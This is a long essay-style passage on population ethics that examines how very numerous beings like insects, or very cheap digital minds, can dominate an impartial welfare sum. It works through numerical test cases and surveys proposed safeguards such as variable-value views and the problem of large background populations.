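# Safeguards that keep an impartial concern for welfare from being dominated by very numerous or very cheap beings

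## How an impartial count of welfare comes to be dominated

An impartial objective is a rule for ranking outcomes that gives equal welfare equal weight, whoever has it. Utilitarianism is the best-known source of such rules, but anyone who compares a programme for humans with one for animals on a single scale is using something similar. The rule mostly gives unsurprising answers when the groups it covers are similar in size and in what it costs to help their members. But once it includes insects, which vastly outnumber humans, or digital minds (computer systems with experiences or interests of their own), which may one day be very cheap to create and to benefit, one class of beings can dominate, meaning that it settles nearly every choice. Domination can also arise between moral theories, when one theory settles nearly every choice because it attaches enormous stakes to them.

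Philosophers have proposed safeguards such as ceilings on what any group can contribute to the total, limits on adding up trivial benefits, protected shares for humans, and bargaining between moral theories. Whether a safeguard works depends on the cause of the domination, which can be the number of beings, how few resources each one needs, or uncertainty.

Any count of welfare needs a view about whose welfare to include and a common scale for measuring it. A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for its own sake. A human infant is a moral patient and a hammer is not, but whether a bee is one depends on disputed science and ethics. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, bases the common scale on each animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have. Suppose that humans range from −50 to 50 and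 chickens from −5 to 5, and that a hen is at −2.5 in a conventional cage and −1.25 in a cage-free barn. Moving the hen from the cage to the barn is worth 1.25, exactly as much as a gain of 1.25 to a human, although the hen's narrower range limits how much it can gain or lose.

Then comes aggregation, the step that combines the welfare of many individuals into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest method is to add. On the total view, as the introductory article *Population Ethics* defines it, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being:

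value = N × Q

where N is the number of individuals and Q their average welfare. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both come to 1,000, so they are equally good. It makes no difference whether extra welfare goes to someone who already exists or to someone new. Nor does the formula put a floor under anyone's share or a ceiling on any group's, so a large enough N makes up for any Q above zero. Derek Parfit called the best-known result the repugnant conclusion: for any world, however happy, there is a better one in which nobody has a life more than barely worth living.

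In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to simply adding up welfare by imagining "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarian theory, he wrote, seems to require everyone to be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit answered that a life millions of times as good as the best human life is hard to picture, but that a very large population raises the same problem and is easy to picture. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from this exchange and argues that technology could produce both such beings and such populations.

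### Numbers

Insects could already dominate an impartial count of welfare. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) derives this from two premises, that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and painful experience, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. At a millionth each, roughly 10^19 insects would count as much as ten trillion humans, while only about eight billion humans exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no stand on whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Jeff Sebo accepts in principle his "rebugnant conclusion", which would favour ants over humans if the ants had more pleasure in total.

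The figure of 10^19 is probably too high for insects. It matches an estimate for soil arthropods in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), which pooled measurements from around 500 sites and gives a twofold uncertainty. More than 95% of those animals are mites and springtails, which are not insects. But the argument still holds with a much lower number. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are about 5 × 10^16 ground-living ants, and if each counted for a millionth as much as a human, together they would count for as much as 50 billion people.

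The millionth may instead be too low. Median estimates from Rethink Priorities, which already include a discount for the chance that the animal feels nothing, are 0.071 of the human welfare range for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. Even the silkworm estimate is 2,000 times a millionth. These estimates are uncertain. The method assumes that welfare consists wholly of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, the low end of the estimated range is zero for all three species, and the researchers call the estimates placeholders.

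A large population can dominate a decision only if the decision can help it, and on this point the case for insects is weaker than their numbers suggest. In an earlier post on invertebrate welfare, Rethink Priorities argued that so little is known about which invertebrates are sentient, and about what would help them, that there is not much to fund yet beyond research. The first test case assumes that this obstacle does not exist.

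In the **many-insects case**, a decision-maker can help humans a lot, help insects a little, or do some of each. All of these beings already exist and would exist under every option.

| Option | Welfare to humans | Welfare to insects | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human option: 1 unit to each of 1,000 humans | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Insect option: 0.000001 unit to each of 10^12 insects | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
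| Mixed option: the same benefits to 900 humans and 8 × 10^11 insects | 900 | 800,000 | 800,900 |

The numbers here and in the two cases below are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. A benefit of a millionth of a unit could be a substantial improvement in the life of a creature with a tiny welfare range, or a barely noticeable improvement in the life of a creature with a larger one.

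On a plain sum, the insect option scores 1,000 times as high as the human option. The mixed option keeps 90% of the human benefit and 80% of the insect benefit, which many people would call a very good compromise, but its total is still 199,100 units below the insect option's. Moving from the insect option to the mixed one gives humans 900 more units and insects 200,000 fewer.

### Cheapness

Digital minds could dominate even if there were only a few of them. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Their paper does not always separate efficiency from headcount, because it lists ease of copying first among the paths to super-beneficiaries. The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes the fair objection that a huge digital population could produce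 most of the world's welfare without getting any more out of each unit of resources than humans do. The difference matters when designing an objective, because a rule that discounts large groups will not stop one giant mind from dominating if it gets more welfare from a power station than a city would.

Software can also be copied as fast as someone supplies hardware, so a digital population could grow exponentially until some other limit stopped it. Its claims on shared resources would grow with it, and the group would never reach a point where it had enough.

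The most general argument for efficiency is that digital minds would cost less to sustain than humans. A digital mind needs no food or housing, does not fall ill, and can meet many of its wants with virtual goods. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would mean 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. They offer this as an illustration, and the commentary points out that they give little evidence for the underlying claim about costs beyond the expectation that hardware will keep getting cheaper.

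Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so speed alone does not produce more experience from the same hardware. But it lets a single individual keep gaining from extra wealth at a nearly constant rate, which humans usually cannot do.

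Other reasons depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, humans are poorly suited to it, because hunger limits how much we enjoy food and boredom wears down most other rewards. Shulman and Bostrom add an evolutionary argument that our pleasures are weaker than our pains. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. An engineer could design a mind without these limits. The commentary argues that this may not be so simple, since a mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. This would be a loss on a theory that values a balance of goods, though not on one that counts only pleasure.

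If welfare is instead the satisfaction of preferences, a designer can give a mind preferences that are trivial to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants a certain red button pressed at least once. Some theories exclude preferences this odd, but a virtual world could also satisfy ordinary preferences, such as those for friendship or knowledge, with few resources. And if welfare is a list of objective goods such as achievement and moral virtue, machines might have these goods to a degree that no human could reach.

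Shulman and Bostrom's argument from size applies more widely and connects digital minds to insects. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare per unit of resources. If it rises faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare rose faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it, and they see no particular reason to expect that.

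They think the number of separate paths makes the conclusion robust. That is partly right, since someone who doubts that superhuman pleasure is possible may still accept that hardware could be cheap. But every path assumes that digital minds can be moral patients, and having many paths doesn't support that assumption.

If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to conclude that humans should give up all their resources and, once humans were no longer useful, perish. Shulman and Bostrom describe this conclusion without endorsing it, and propose a division of resources that leaves humans a small share. They also think that people who reject utilitarianism have less protection than they suppose. For example, a universal basic income might be paid equally to every person of equal moral status. If digital minds qualified and multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below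 what a human needs to stay alive.

In the **cheap-minds case**, a decision-maker divides 100 units of resources between humans and digital minds. The resources that sustain one human can sustain 10 digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare, so a unit of resources produces 1,000 times as much welfare when spent on digital minds. If a unit spent on humans yields 1 unit of welfare, giving everything to humans yields 100, an even split yields 50,050, and giving everything to digital minds yields 100,000. Every unit moved from humans to digital minds adds 999 to the total, so maximizing the total leaves the humans with nothing.

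The size of the ratio hardly matters to that outcome. With constant returns on both sides, a digital mind only 1% more efficient than a human would also get everything. The ratio of 1,000 only makes a token share for humans seem like a small sacrifice, since reserving one unit for them lowers the total by about 1%. The digital minds may already exist, or the resources may be what would bring them into existence. Some of the safeguards treat these two cases differently, although a plain sum does not.

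### Uncertainty

Large enough numbers of insects or digital minds can dominate the count even if, as many people would reply, insects probably do not matter at all and digital minds probably will not. This is because the standard way of acting on probabilities is to multiply the welfare at stake by the probability that it matters, so a large enough population can outweigh a low probability.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, expressed as a number, and credence is the probability that the decision-maker gives to the theory. To score an option, multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results:

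expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 2) + …

The option with the highest score is the one to choose. This is the ordinary expected-value rule with moral theories in place of states of the world, and it requires the theories to share a common unit.

One of the book's examples shows the appeal. An agent is split 50:50 over whether chimpanzee welfare has significant moral value or none. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. She knows the third option is not the best on either view, but it is plainly the sensible choice because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible, and only a rule that counts the stakes as well as the probabilities can explain this.

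Acting only on the theory that seems most likely would exclude low-credence theories, but the answer would then depend on how finely one divides the theories. Someone with 80% credence that insects do not matter would ignore them. If she instead split that view into five theories, one for each of her reasons for holding it, and gave each 16% credence, the view that insects matter would become the most likely theory at 20%, even though her credence in it had not changed.

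*Moral Uncertainty* also argues against treating doubts about ethics differently from doubts about facts. In its example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken. The same goes for insects, because people who say "they might not matter" usually don't separate the two doubts.

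When moral theories are weighted by what is at stake as well as by credence, a theory with little credence can outweigh the rest if its stakes are large enough. Greaves and Ord show this for theories about the value of populations in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value increasingly favours the option that is best on the total view or its close relatives, even if the decision-maker thinks those theories unlikely. This happens because doubling a population at the same average welfare doubles its value on the total view but doesn't change its value on a view that looks only at the average.

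At the extreme this becomes fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of enormous stakes overrides everything else. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying scores +9.99, and gives 1% to an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so he must not lie. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so keeping quiet scores minus infinity as well. Once he also gives some credence to theories on which each option is infinitely right, neither option has a defined score. The book's main answer is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is purely factual, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either, which is true but of little help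 to someone who has to build a working objective.

The **doubtful-insects case** is the same as the many-insects case, except that the decision-maker has 80% credence that insects do not matter and 20% that they do. It involves no infinities or tiny probabilities. Benefits to humans count in full either way, so the human option still scores 1,000. The mixed option scores 900 for its humans plus 20% of 800,000 for its insects, or 160,900. The insect option wins with 20% of a million, or 200,000. The doubt about insects reduces its score from 1,000 times the human option's to 200 times.

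Which option ranks first depends on how likely she thinks it is that insects matter. The human option comes first only if she puts that probability below 0.0125%. The mixed option comes first between 0.0125% and 0.45%, so maximizing a plain expected sum sometimes leads to the compromise, but only within that narrow band. Above 0.45% the insect option comes first, though it already beats the human option above 0.1%, the ratio of their totals. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability that bees, black soldier flies or silkworms are sentient below 1%. For someone who accepts that floor and thinks sentience is enough to make a being matter, the insect option wins even at 1%, with 10,000 expected units against 8,900 for the mixed option and 1,000 for the human one.

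## Deciding whether the domination is a mistake

The insect option's win needs a remedy only if it is a mistake. If the sum is right, a safeguard makes the objective worse, because it steers decisions away from the better option. If the welfare figures are wrong, the remedy is to correct them, because a rule that limits insects' influence would still limit it after their welfare had been measured properly.

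### The case for accepting the result

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) gives the fullest defence. Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves (hedonism), that a world is better the more total welfare it contains (totalism), and that we ought to do whatever produces the best world (maximisation). He adds that insects and many other small creatures might be sentient (capable of pleasure and pain), and that creatures with bigger brains and longer lives tend to have more welfare each. From these premises he concludes that if a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of humans, we should create the ants, other things being equal. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion, a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion with ants in place of people.

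Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up hedonism, totalism or maximisation. Without hedonism, one might deny that human and ant welfare are comparable. Without totalism, more total pleasure need not be better, and without maximisation, we may be free not to produce the best world. Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to give up any of the three. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem absurd, and that self-interest, speciesism and insensitivity to large numbers would make this one seem absurd to us even if it were true. Human-sized lives also seem normal only from our perspective. A few giant minds would see a world of billions of humans as a repugnant conclusion, and a vast population of tiny minds would see us as utility monsters.

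The appeal to bias gives us no evidence for the conclusion. It shows only that our recoil is poor evidence against it, if we would recoil whether or not the conclusion was true. The case for the conclusion still rests on the three utilitarian claims, which Sebo assumes for the sake of argument. He thinks that in practice most people should follow a mixed theory that includes rights.

Sebo also expects that even a utilitarian can mostly put humans first for now. We know how to improve human lives but know little about improving insect lives. Many insects have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so creating more insects might add more pain than pleasure. And human choices will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the far future and how well they live, so looking after humanity now may be the best way to help everyone later.

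Sebo calls the first and last of these reasons plausible but not decisive, and they give humans limited protection. They weaken as we learn more about small animals, and most of them don't apply in the test cases, which assume that the help works. The remaining argument is that humans are useful, but an objective that values humans for their usefulness will stop valuing them once digital minds can do the same work. Sebo accepts something close to this, since he thinks the best future population will probably contain either far more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger.

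Schwitzgebel draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of sum in a blog post, *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025). The yayfly comes from a novel by Ned Beauman, in which an engineer breeds insects that spend their few adult hours in bliss. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that yayflies are sentient, and that each, if sentient, would get a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. Suppose also that the resources that sustain one human could produce 100 million yayflies a day for 100,000 days, a generously rounded human lifespan. The expected pleasure is then 10,000 human lifetimes' worth. (The post gives 1,000, an arithmetical slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Schwitzgebel invites readers who find this result wrong to doubt classical utilitarianism. One reader replied that rejecting classical utilitarianism would not be enough to avoid the result, because anyone who thinks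 that pleasure is good for a being, and that more welfare is always better, reaches the same conclusion.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the principles

In their essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong apply this pressure to authors who stop short of radical conclusions, such as Jonathan Birch. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. He asks for precautions wherever sentience is a realistic possibility, as he thinks it is for all adult insects. The precautions must be proportionate to the risk, as judged by panels of citizens. No ordinary panel would demolish London to prevent the insect deaths there every year, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why not, given how many more animals than people live in the city.

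They then imagine a panel that gives each species seats according to its population, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects are 10% likely to have a millionth of human sentience, they would hold about a hundred seats for every human one. That figure depends on the overestimate of 10^19 insects. If we count only the 5 × 10^16 ground-living ants, they would hold about five seats for every eight human ones. Humans would then keep a majority, though counting other insects might overturn it.

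The essay also discusses Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*, which treats several views as serious possibilities: that insects and AI systems are moral patients, that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, that welfare adds up across individuals, and that equal interests count equally regardless of species or material. Together, these views imply that someone at the switch of a runaway trolley should save two ants rather than a human stranger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that each view could be a serious possibility without the combination being one. Sebo avoids radical advice by appealing to special relationships, our limited ability to help, and policies that benefit both humans and animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, it is unclear why we should be entitled to meet our own needs first.

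The problem affects rights-based ethics as well as utilitarianism. Many people who base ethics on rights accept that a being with at least a human capacity for conscious deliberation deserves at least the same rights as a human. If AI systems reach that capacity, are numerous, and want different things from us, giving them equal rights could also push human interests aside.

The two authors jointly defend only the conditional claim that if certain common principles are right, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. In the version of the essay published in the journal *Ethics* in April 2026, they add that they are "of two minds" about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept this lower priority for humanity, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

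A designer who adds a safeguard is taking the second course, and should be able to name the principle the safeguard qualifies and explain why. In the test cases, the best grounds for qualifying it are that the plain sum rules out a compromise that keeps most of the benefit to both sides in the many-insects case, and leaves humans with nothing in the cheap-minds case. It is not enough that insects or digital minds come out ahead. Someone who accepts both results has no reason to add a safeguard.

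### Checking the figures

Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's pleasures and pains are, so Rethink Priorities started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or compare options. Its researchers listed roughly a hundred traits that might vary with the intensity of experience and searched the scientific literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species. They fed the results into several models and ran simulations to get a range of estimates. Besides the discount for the chance that an animal feels nothing, they adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than we do.

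The uncertainty intervals for these estimates are very wide. The median estimate for a shrimp's welfare range is 0.031 of a human's, but the 90% interval runs from zero to 1.149, which is more than a human's. For black soldier flies, the top of the interval is 0.196. The researchers argue that dropping the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter might reduce the estimates by about two-thirds, but not by much more.

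An objective that maximises expected welfare should use the mean welfare range rather than the median. The means are higher because a small chance of a wide range pulls them up. In the project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, one set of models gives means of 0.19 for shrimp and 0.044 for black soldier flies. Rethink Priorities later turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, where the means are 0.27 and 0.073. Bob Fischer, the project's leader, writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method has not changed and that the estimates will change as researchers learn more.

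Critics think the method favours small animals. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the method scores traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" although bonobo social life is probably far more complex. A list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 might also favour cognitively sophisticated animals, which probably have a greater number of narrow abilities. In reply, Fischer agreed that low confidence is right and called the models "toy models", but he pointed out that the errors go in both directions. Scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates, while correcting for the scarcity of research on fish and flies would raise theirs.

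*Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project* adds that the method counts some evidence several times, since an animal that shows fear-like behaviour will probably show anxiety-like and panic-like behaviour too. It also objects that the results can be read in two ways. Black soldier flies score positively on 12 of 46 traits, including depression-like behaviour, which could mean that flies may well be sentient or that the traits are poor evidence of sentience. Someone who starts out giving fly sentience a 0.01% chance will lean towards the second. Fischer concedes the double counting, but thinks 0.01% is probably overconfident given how poorly scientists understand consciousness.

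The estimates stay high partly because they average several models. *Two critiques* gives the weights as 60% for the trait scores, 30% for neuron counts and similar measures, and 10% for a model on which every species has the same welfare range. (Rethink Priorities had left this last model out of its 2023 estimates because critics could have accused it of biasing them in favour of animals.) A model that puts flies near zero can remove only its own share of the average. So neuron counts cut a fly's score by about 30%, while the equal-range model alone keeps it at a tenth or more of a human's before any adjustment for sentience. In response to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Fischer similarly argued that even 20% credence that animals have no welfare range at all would not cut the estimates tenfold.

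How wrong would the figures have to be to reverse the many-insects case? The human option provides 1,000 units, and there are a trillion insects to help, so

break-even benefit per insect = 1,000 ÷ 10^12 = one billionth of a unit

Below that, the human option beats the insect option. Including the mixed option shifts the boundaries a little. The human option then ranks first when each insect gains less than about 0.125 billionths of a unit, the mixed option ranks first between there and about 4.5 billionths, and the insect option ranks first above that. The case as stated gives each insect a thousand billionths, far above these boundaries.

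Suppose one unit is a tenth of a human's welfare range, so each human in the case gets a large benefit. The table shows how much of its own range each insect would have to gain for the insect option to match the human one. It uses neuron counts from *Two critiques*, about 100,000 for a black soldier fly and 86 billion for a human.

| Assumption about the fly's welfare range | Fraction of the human range | Gain needed, as a share of the fly's range |
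|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' median | 0.013 | 1 part in 130 million |
| Proportional to neurons | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| Proportional to neurons, with a 0.01% chance of sentience | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 86% |
| Proportional to the square of neurons | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 74 times the whole range, so impossible |

Dividing Rethink Priorities' figure by 1,000 would therefore not make the human option better if the programme helped each fly even slightly. To favour the human option, someone would have to combine a steep discount for small brains with near-certainty that flies feel nothing, or use an even steeper discount. The number of insects a programme can reach matters just as much. If the programme reached a million rather than a trillion, the break-even benefit would rise to a thousandth of a unit, or nearly 1% of the fly's range on Rethink Priorities' figure.

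Some doubts concern more than the choice of numbers. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer himself thinks the method does not apply to silkworms or to anything as simple or simpler. That would exclude the mites and springtails that make up most soil arthropods. *The acuity problem* argues that the right weights for different species are even less determinate than earlier critics supposed, which makes it harder to justify any trade-off between, say, farmed insects and chickens. These are good reasons to distrust a precise ranking, but they don't show that the insect figure is below a billionth.

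Better estimates are even less likely to help in the case of digital minds. If these minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources, giving the resources to them produces more expected welfare whenever the probability that they are moral patients is above 0.1%.

### Tests for a safeguard

If neither accepting the result nor correcting the figures is satisfactory, the designer needs a rule. The first requirement is that it prevent domination both by very numerous beings with little welfare each and by a few super-beneficiaries.

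A rule that protects only humans can be accused of self-serving bias, even though it seems to solve both problems. Its defenders usually say that humans outrank insects because our minds are more sophisticated. By that reasoning, a much more sophisticated AI system should outrank us, and its minor interests might justify sacrificing our major ones, just as we would sacrifice ten million ants to save a person. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call it "suspiciously self-serving" to put the highest moral threshold just below ourselves and deny that anything could stand above it. Lohmar, in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, rejects the view that insect-sized benefits are irrelevant when weighed against significant human ones.

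Choosing another human trait does not help much. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider complex agency, social relationships, intellect and creativity, and think that AI, and to some extent animal research, threatens our claim to be special in each. A convenient rule can still be correct, and people may openly defend loyalty to their own species. But an objective based on that loyalty is no longer impartial, and digital minds could adopt the same rule in their own favour. One way to check for bias is to state the rule without naming any species and ask whether we would still accept it if we were the insects or the less efficient users of resources.

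A safeguard should also let large nonhuman interests sometimes outweigh human ones. Suppose the 1,000 humans in the many-insects case stood to gain only a hundredth of a unit each, a small convenience, while each of the trillion insects would escape suffering worth a thousandth of a unit. The humans would gain 10 units in total and the insects a billion. A rule that still favored the humans would in effect exclude insects from the count, and a designer could do that more honestly by giving them no weight.

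Consistency matters because an objective has to rank many options. If a rule ranks the mixed option above the insect option, the insect option above the human option, and the human option above the mixed one, then whatever the decision-maker picks, the rule ranks something else higher. A rule should also give the same result whether a thousand small decisions are made separately or together. Many philosophers also want separability, the principle that beings unaffected by a choice should not alter which option is better. For example, whether to help people here should not depend on how many ants are living undisturbed on another continent. The plain sum meets all three requirements, which is a large part of its appeal.

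Finally, a safeguard should be hard to game. A limit on what each group can contribute does little if someone can avoid it by listing ants, bees and beetles as three groups instead of one. Digital minds make this harder to prevent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the same AI hardware and software may serve many roles, which makes it hard to tell one moral patient from another. If a rule gives every individual a protected share, the owner of a system that could count as one mind or a thousand has a reason to have it counted as a thousand.

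Relabelling changes nobody's welfare, so it should never change the verdict. Copying is harder to judge, because a copy of a sentient mind has welfare of its own, and ignoring that welfare would be unfair. But if every copy brings a new claim on shared resources, whoever controls ten digital minds can increase their share by copying them until there are a hundred.

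## Making each extra individual count for less

One way to limit the influence of copying is to count each additional life slightly less than the one before. Philosophers and economists first developed such rules to avoid Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a huge number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of good ones. The same rules should also help keep insects and easily created minds from dominating.

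### A ceiling on what numbers can add

Adding people seems to matter more when few exist than when many do. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, built a family of views on that thought. These variable value views replace the headcount N in the total view's formula with a function of it:

value = Q × g(N)

The value of a population is Q × g(N), where Q is average welfare and N is the number of individuals. The function g rises with N, but more and more slowly, and it never passes a ceiling. In small populations g(N) can stay close to N, so the view behaves like the total view. In very large ones g is almost flat, so value depends almost entirely on the average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed this formula under the name Theory X′. A more general version is f(Q) × g(N), where f rises with Q.

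Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, recall that a view of Ng's form, which multiplies average welfare by a function g of population size N, avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if g is bounded. Take g(N) = N ÷ (1 + N/K), which always stays below K, and set K at 10 billion. Ten billion people at level 100 then score 500 billion, while people at level 1 score less than 10 billion however many of them there are. On the total view, slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 would be better than the ten billion at level 100.

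None of this changes the many-insects case, because the same beings exist under all three options. If there are M of them, average welfare is the total divided by M, and

value = total welfare × g(M)/M

The last factor is the same for every option, so the insect option still adds 1,000 times as much as the human option. The general version gives the same ranking, since a higher total always means a higher average when M is fixed. These views discount additional lives, so they don't discount a benefit to a trillion insects that already exist.

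The ceiling can matter in the case of minds that need few resources, if the resources would create those minds. Suppose nobody else exists and one unit of resources sustains either one human at welfare 1 or ten digital minds at welfare 100 each. The table adds a variation in which one unit sustains 100,000 small digital minds at welfare 0.01 each, for the same total welfare as the ten. It uses the same g, with K set at 1,000.

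| Use of the 100 units | Total welfare | Score with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 1 | 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 digital minds at 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 million small digital minds at 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 |

The ceiling keeps the small minds from outweighing the humans, but it doesn't stop the 1,000 better-off minds from doing so, because they have higher average welfare as well as greater numbers. Once g is nearly flat, adding a human to a world of such minds makes that world worse by lowering its average welfare.

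### How a large background undoes the ceiling

The small minds score only 10 because the table assumes that nobody else exists. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, worked out what happens when there is a large background population, meaning beings whose existence and welfare don't depend on the decision-maker's choice. The reasoning is easiest to follow for average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare alone.

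Suppose the background contains B beings with average welfare c, and an option adds n beings with average welfare Q. The new average is

(B × c + n × Q) ÷ (B + n) = c + n × (Q − c) ÷ (B + n)

The first term on the right, c, is the same for every option. If B is far larger than n under every option, B + n is nearly the same too. The ranking then depends only on n × (Q − c), the sum of the amounts by which the added beings' welfare exceeds c. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks outcomes by such a sum, with c as the critical level. On this view, adding a life makes the world better if its welfare is above c and worse if it is below. When c is zero, this is the total view.

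Tarsney and Thomas's first theorem shows that when critical-level utilitarianism ranks one option above another, average utilitarianism does too, provided the background population is large enough and its average welfare equals the critical level, c. As the background grows, the two views also converge on how much better one option is than another, so the agreement extends to choices between gambles. The theorem includes a formula for how large the background has to be. With no background, average utilitarianism ranks the 100 humans at welfare 1 above the 10 million small minds at 0.01. By the formula, adding 9,910 background beings at welfare zero is enough to reverse that ranking.

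Their second theorem extends the result to variable value views. As the background population grows, g gets so close to its ceiling that adding more beings barely changes it, so they affect the score almost entirely through the average. With a billion background beings with zero welfare, the 100 humans in the table score about 0.0001 and the small minds about 0.099. The ratio is 990 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 on the plain sum.

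There is no general formula for how large the background must be for these views, because g can be nearly linear up to any population size. But while g is nearly linear, the view agrees with the plain sum. So if c is near zero, the ceiling matters only at intermediate sizes, where the population is large enough for g to curve and the choice still affects a large part of the population.

A well-off background population would still protect the humans. If its average welfare were 0.5, each small mind would count as a loss of 0.49 and each human as a gain of 0.5. Counting insects removes this protection. Suppose eight billion humans live at level 10, so the critical level is 10. If we also count the 5 × 10^16 ground-living ants that Rosenberg and colleagues estimate, each with a millionth of a human's welfare, the average falls to about 0.00001. A small mind at 0.01, which was far below the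 critical level, is now far above it and counts almost in full, even if the choice does not affect the ants.

### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate the size of the real background population from Earth's past, which no present choice can change. At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time. If a tenth of them die each year, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. The same calculation for vertebrates, with 10^13 alive at a time over 500 million years, gives 5 × 10^20. Both estimates are deliberately low and leave out insects.

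The future population could be larger still. If the human population stayed at today's size for another billion years, about 10^17 more people would live, and a civilisation that spread through space and ran digital minds might support 10^52 lives. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we could reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our reach and count as background. They call this argument speculative, and it deserves much less weight than the count of past animals.

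Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of the background population is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, because most wild animals are small and die young. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of that population, the average could be anything.

They also show that the size of the background population affects how much average welfare the present generation should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. They assume that 10^10 people are alive now at level 1, that 10^17 future people at level 2 will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen, and that the background average is zero. With no background population, average utilitarianism recommends that each present person give up about two billionths of a unit for every one-in-a-billion cut in the risk. Adding 10^13 background beings, far fewer than the future population, raises this to about four millionths.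 With 10^20 it rises to about 0.02, which is almost exactly the critical-level answer.

### Ignoring or discounting the background

Some readers suggested to Tarsney and Thomas that simple animals should each count as less than one individual when we measure a population's size. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has developed such a view, with an illustrative weight of one fiftieth for a mouse. Tarsney and Thomas object that unequal weights seem to conflict with impartiality and would have to be extremely small to help. Kagan's figure still leaves a background population of about 10^16, and weighting by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons leaves about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population. Even without animals, the background population would include past humans, who outnumber living ones by more than ten to one.

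Another suggestion is to ignore everything the decision-maker cannot affect, including the past. Doing so means giving up the idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and it can bring people with identical values into conflict. In Tarsney and Thomas's example (the names are mine), Ann chooses first and Ben later, and each maximises average welfare among those who live from then on.

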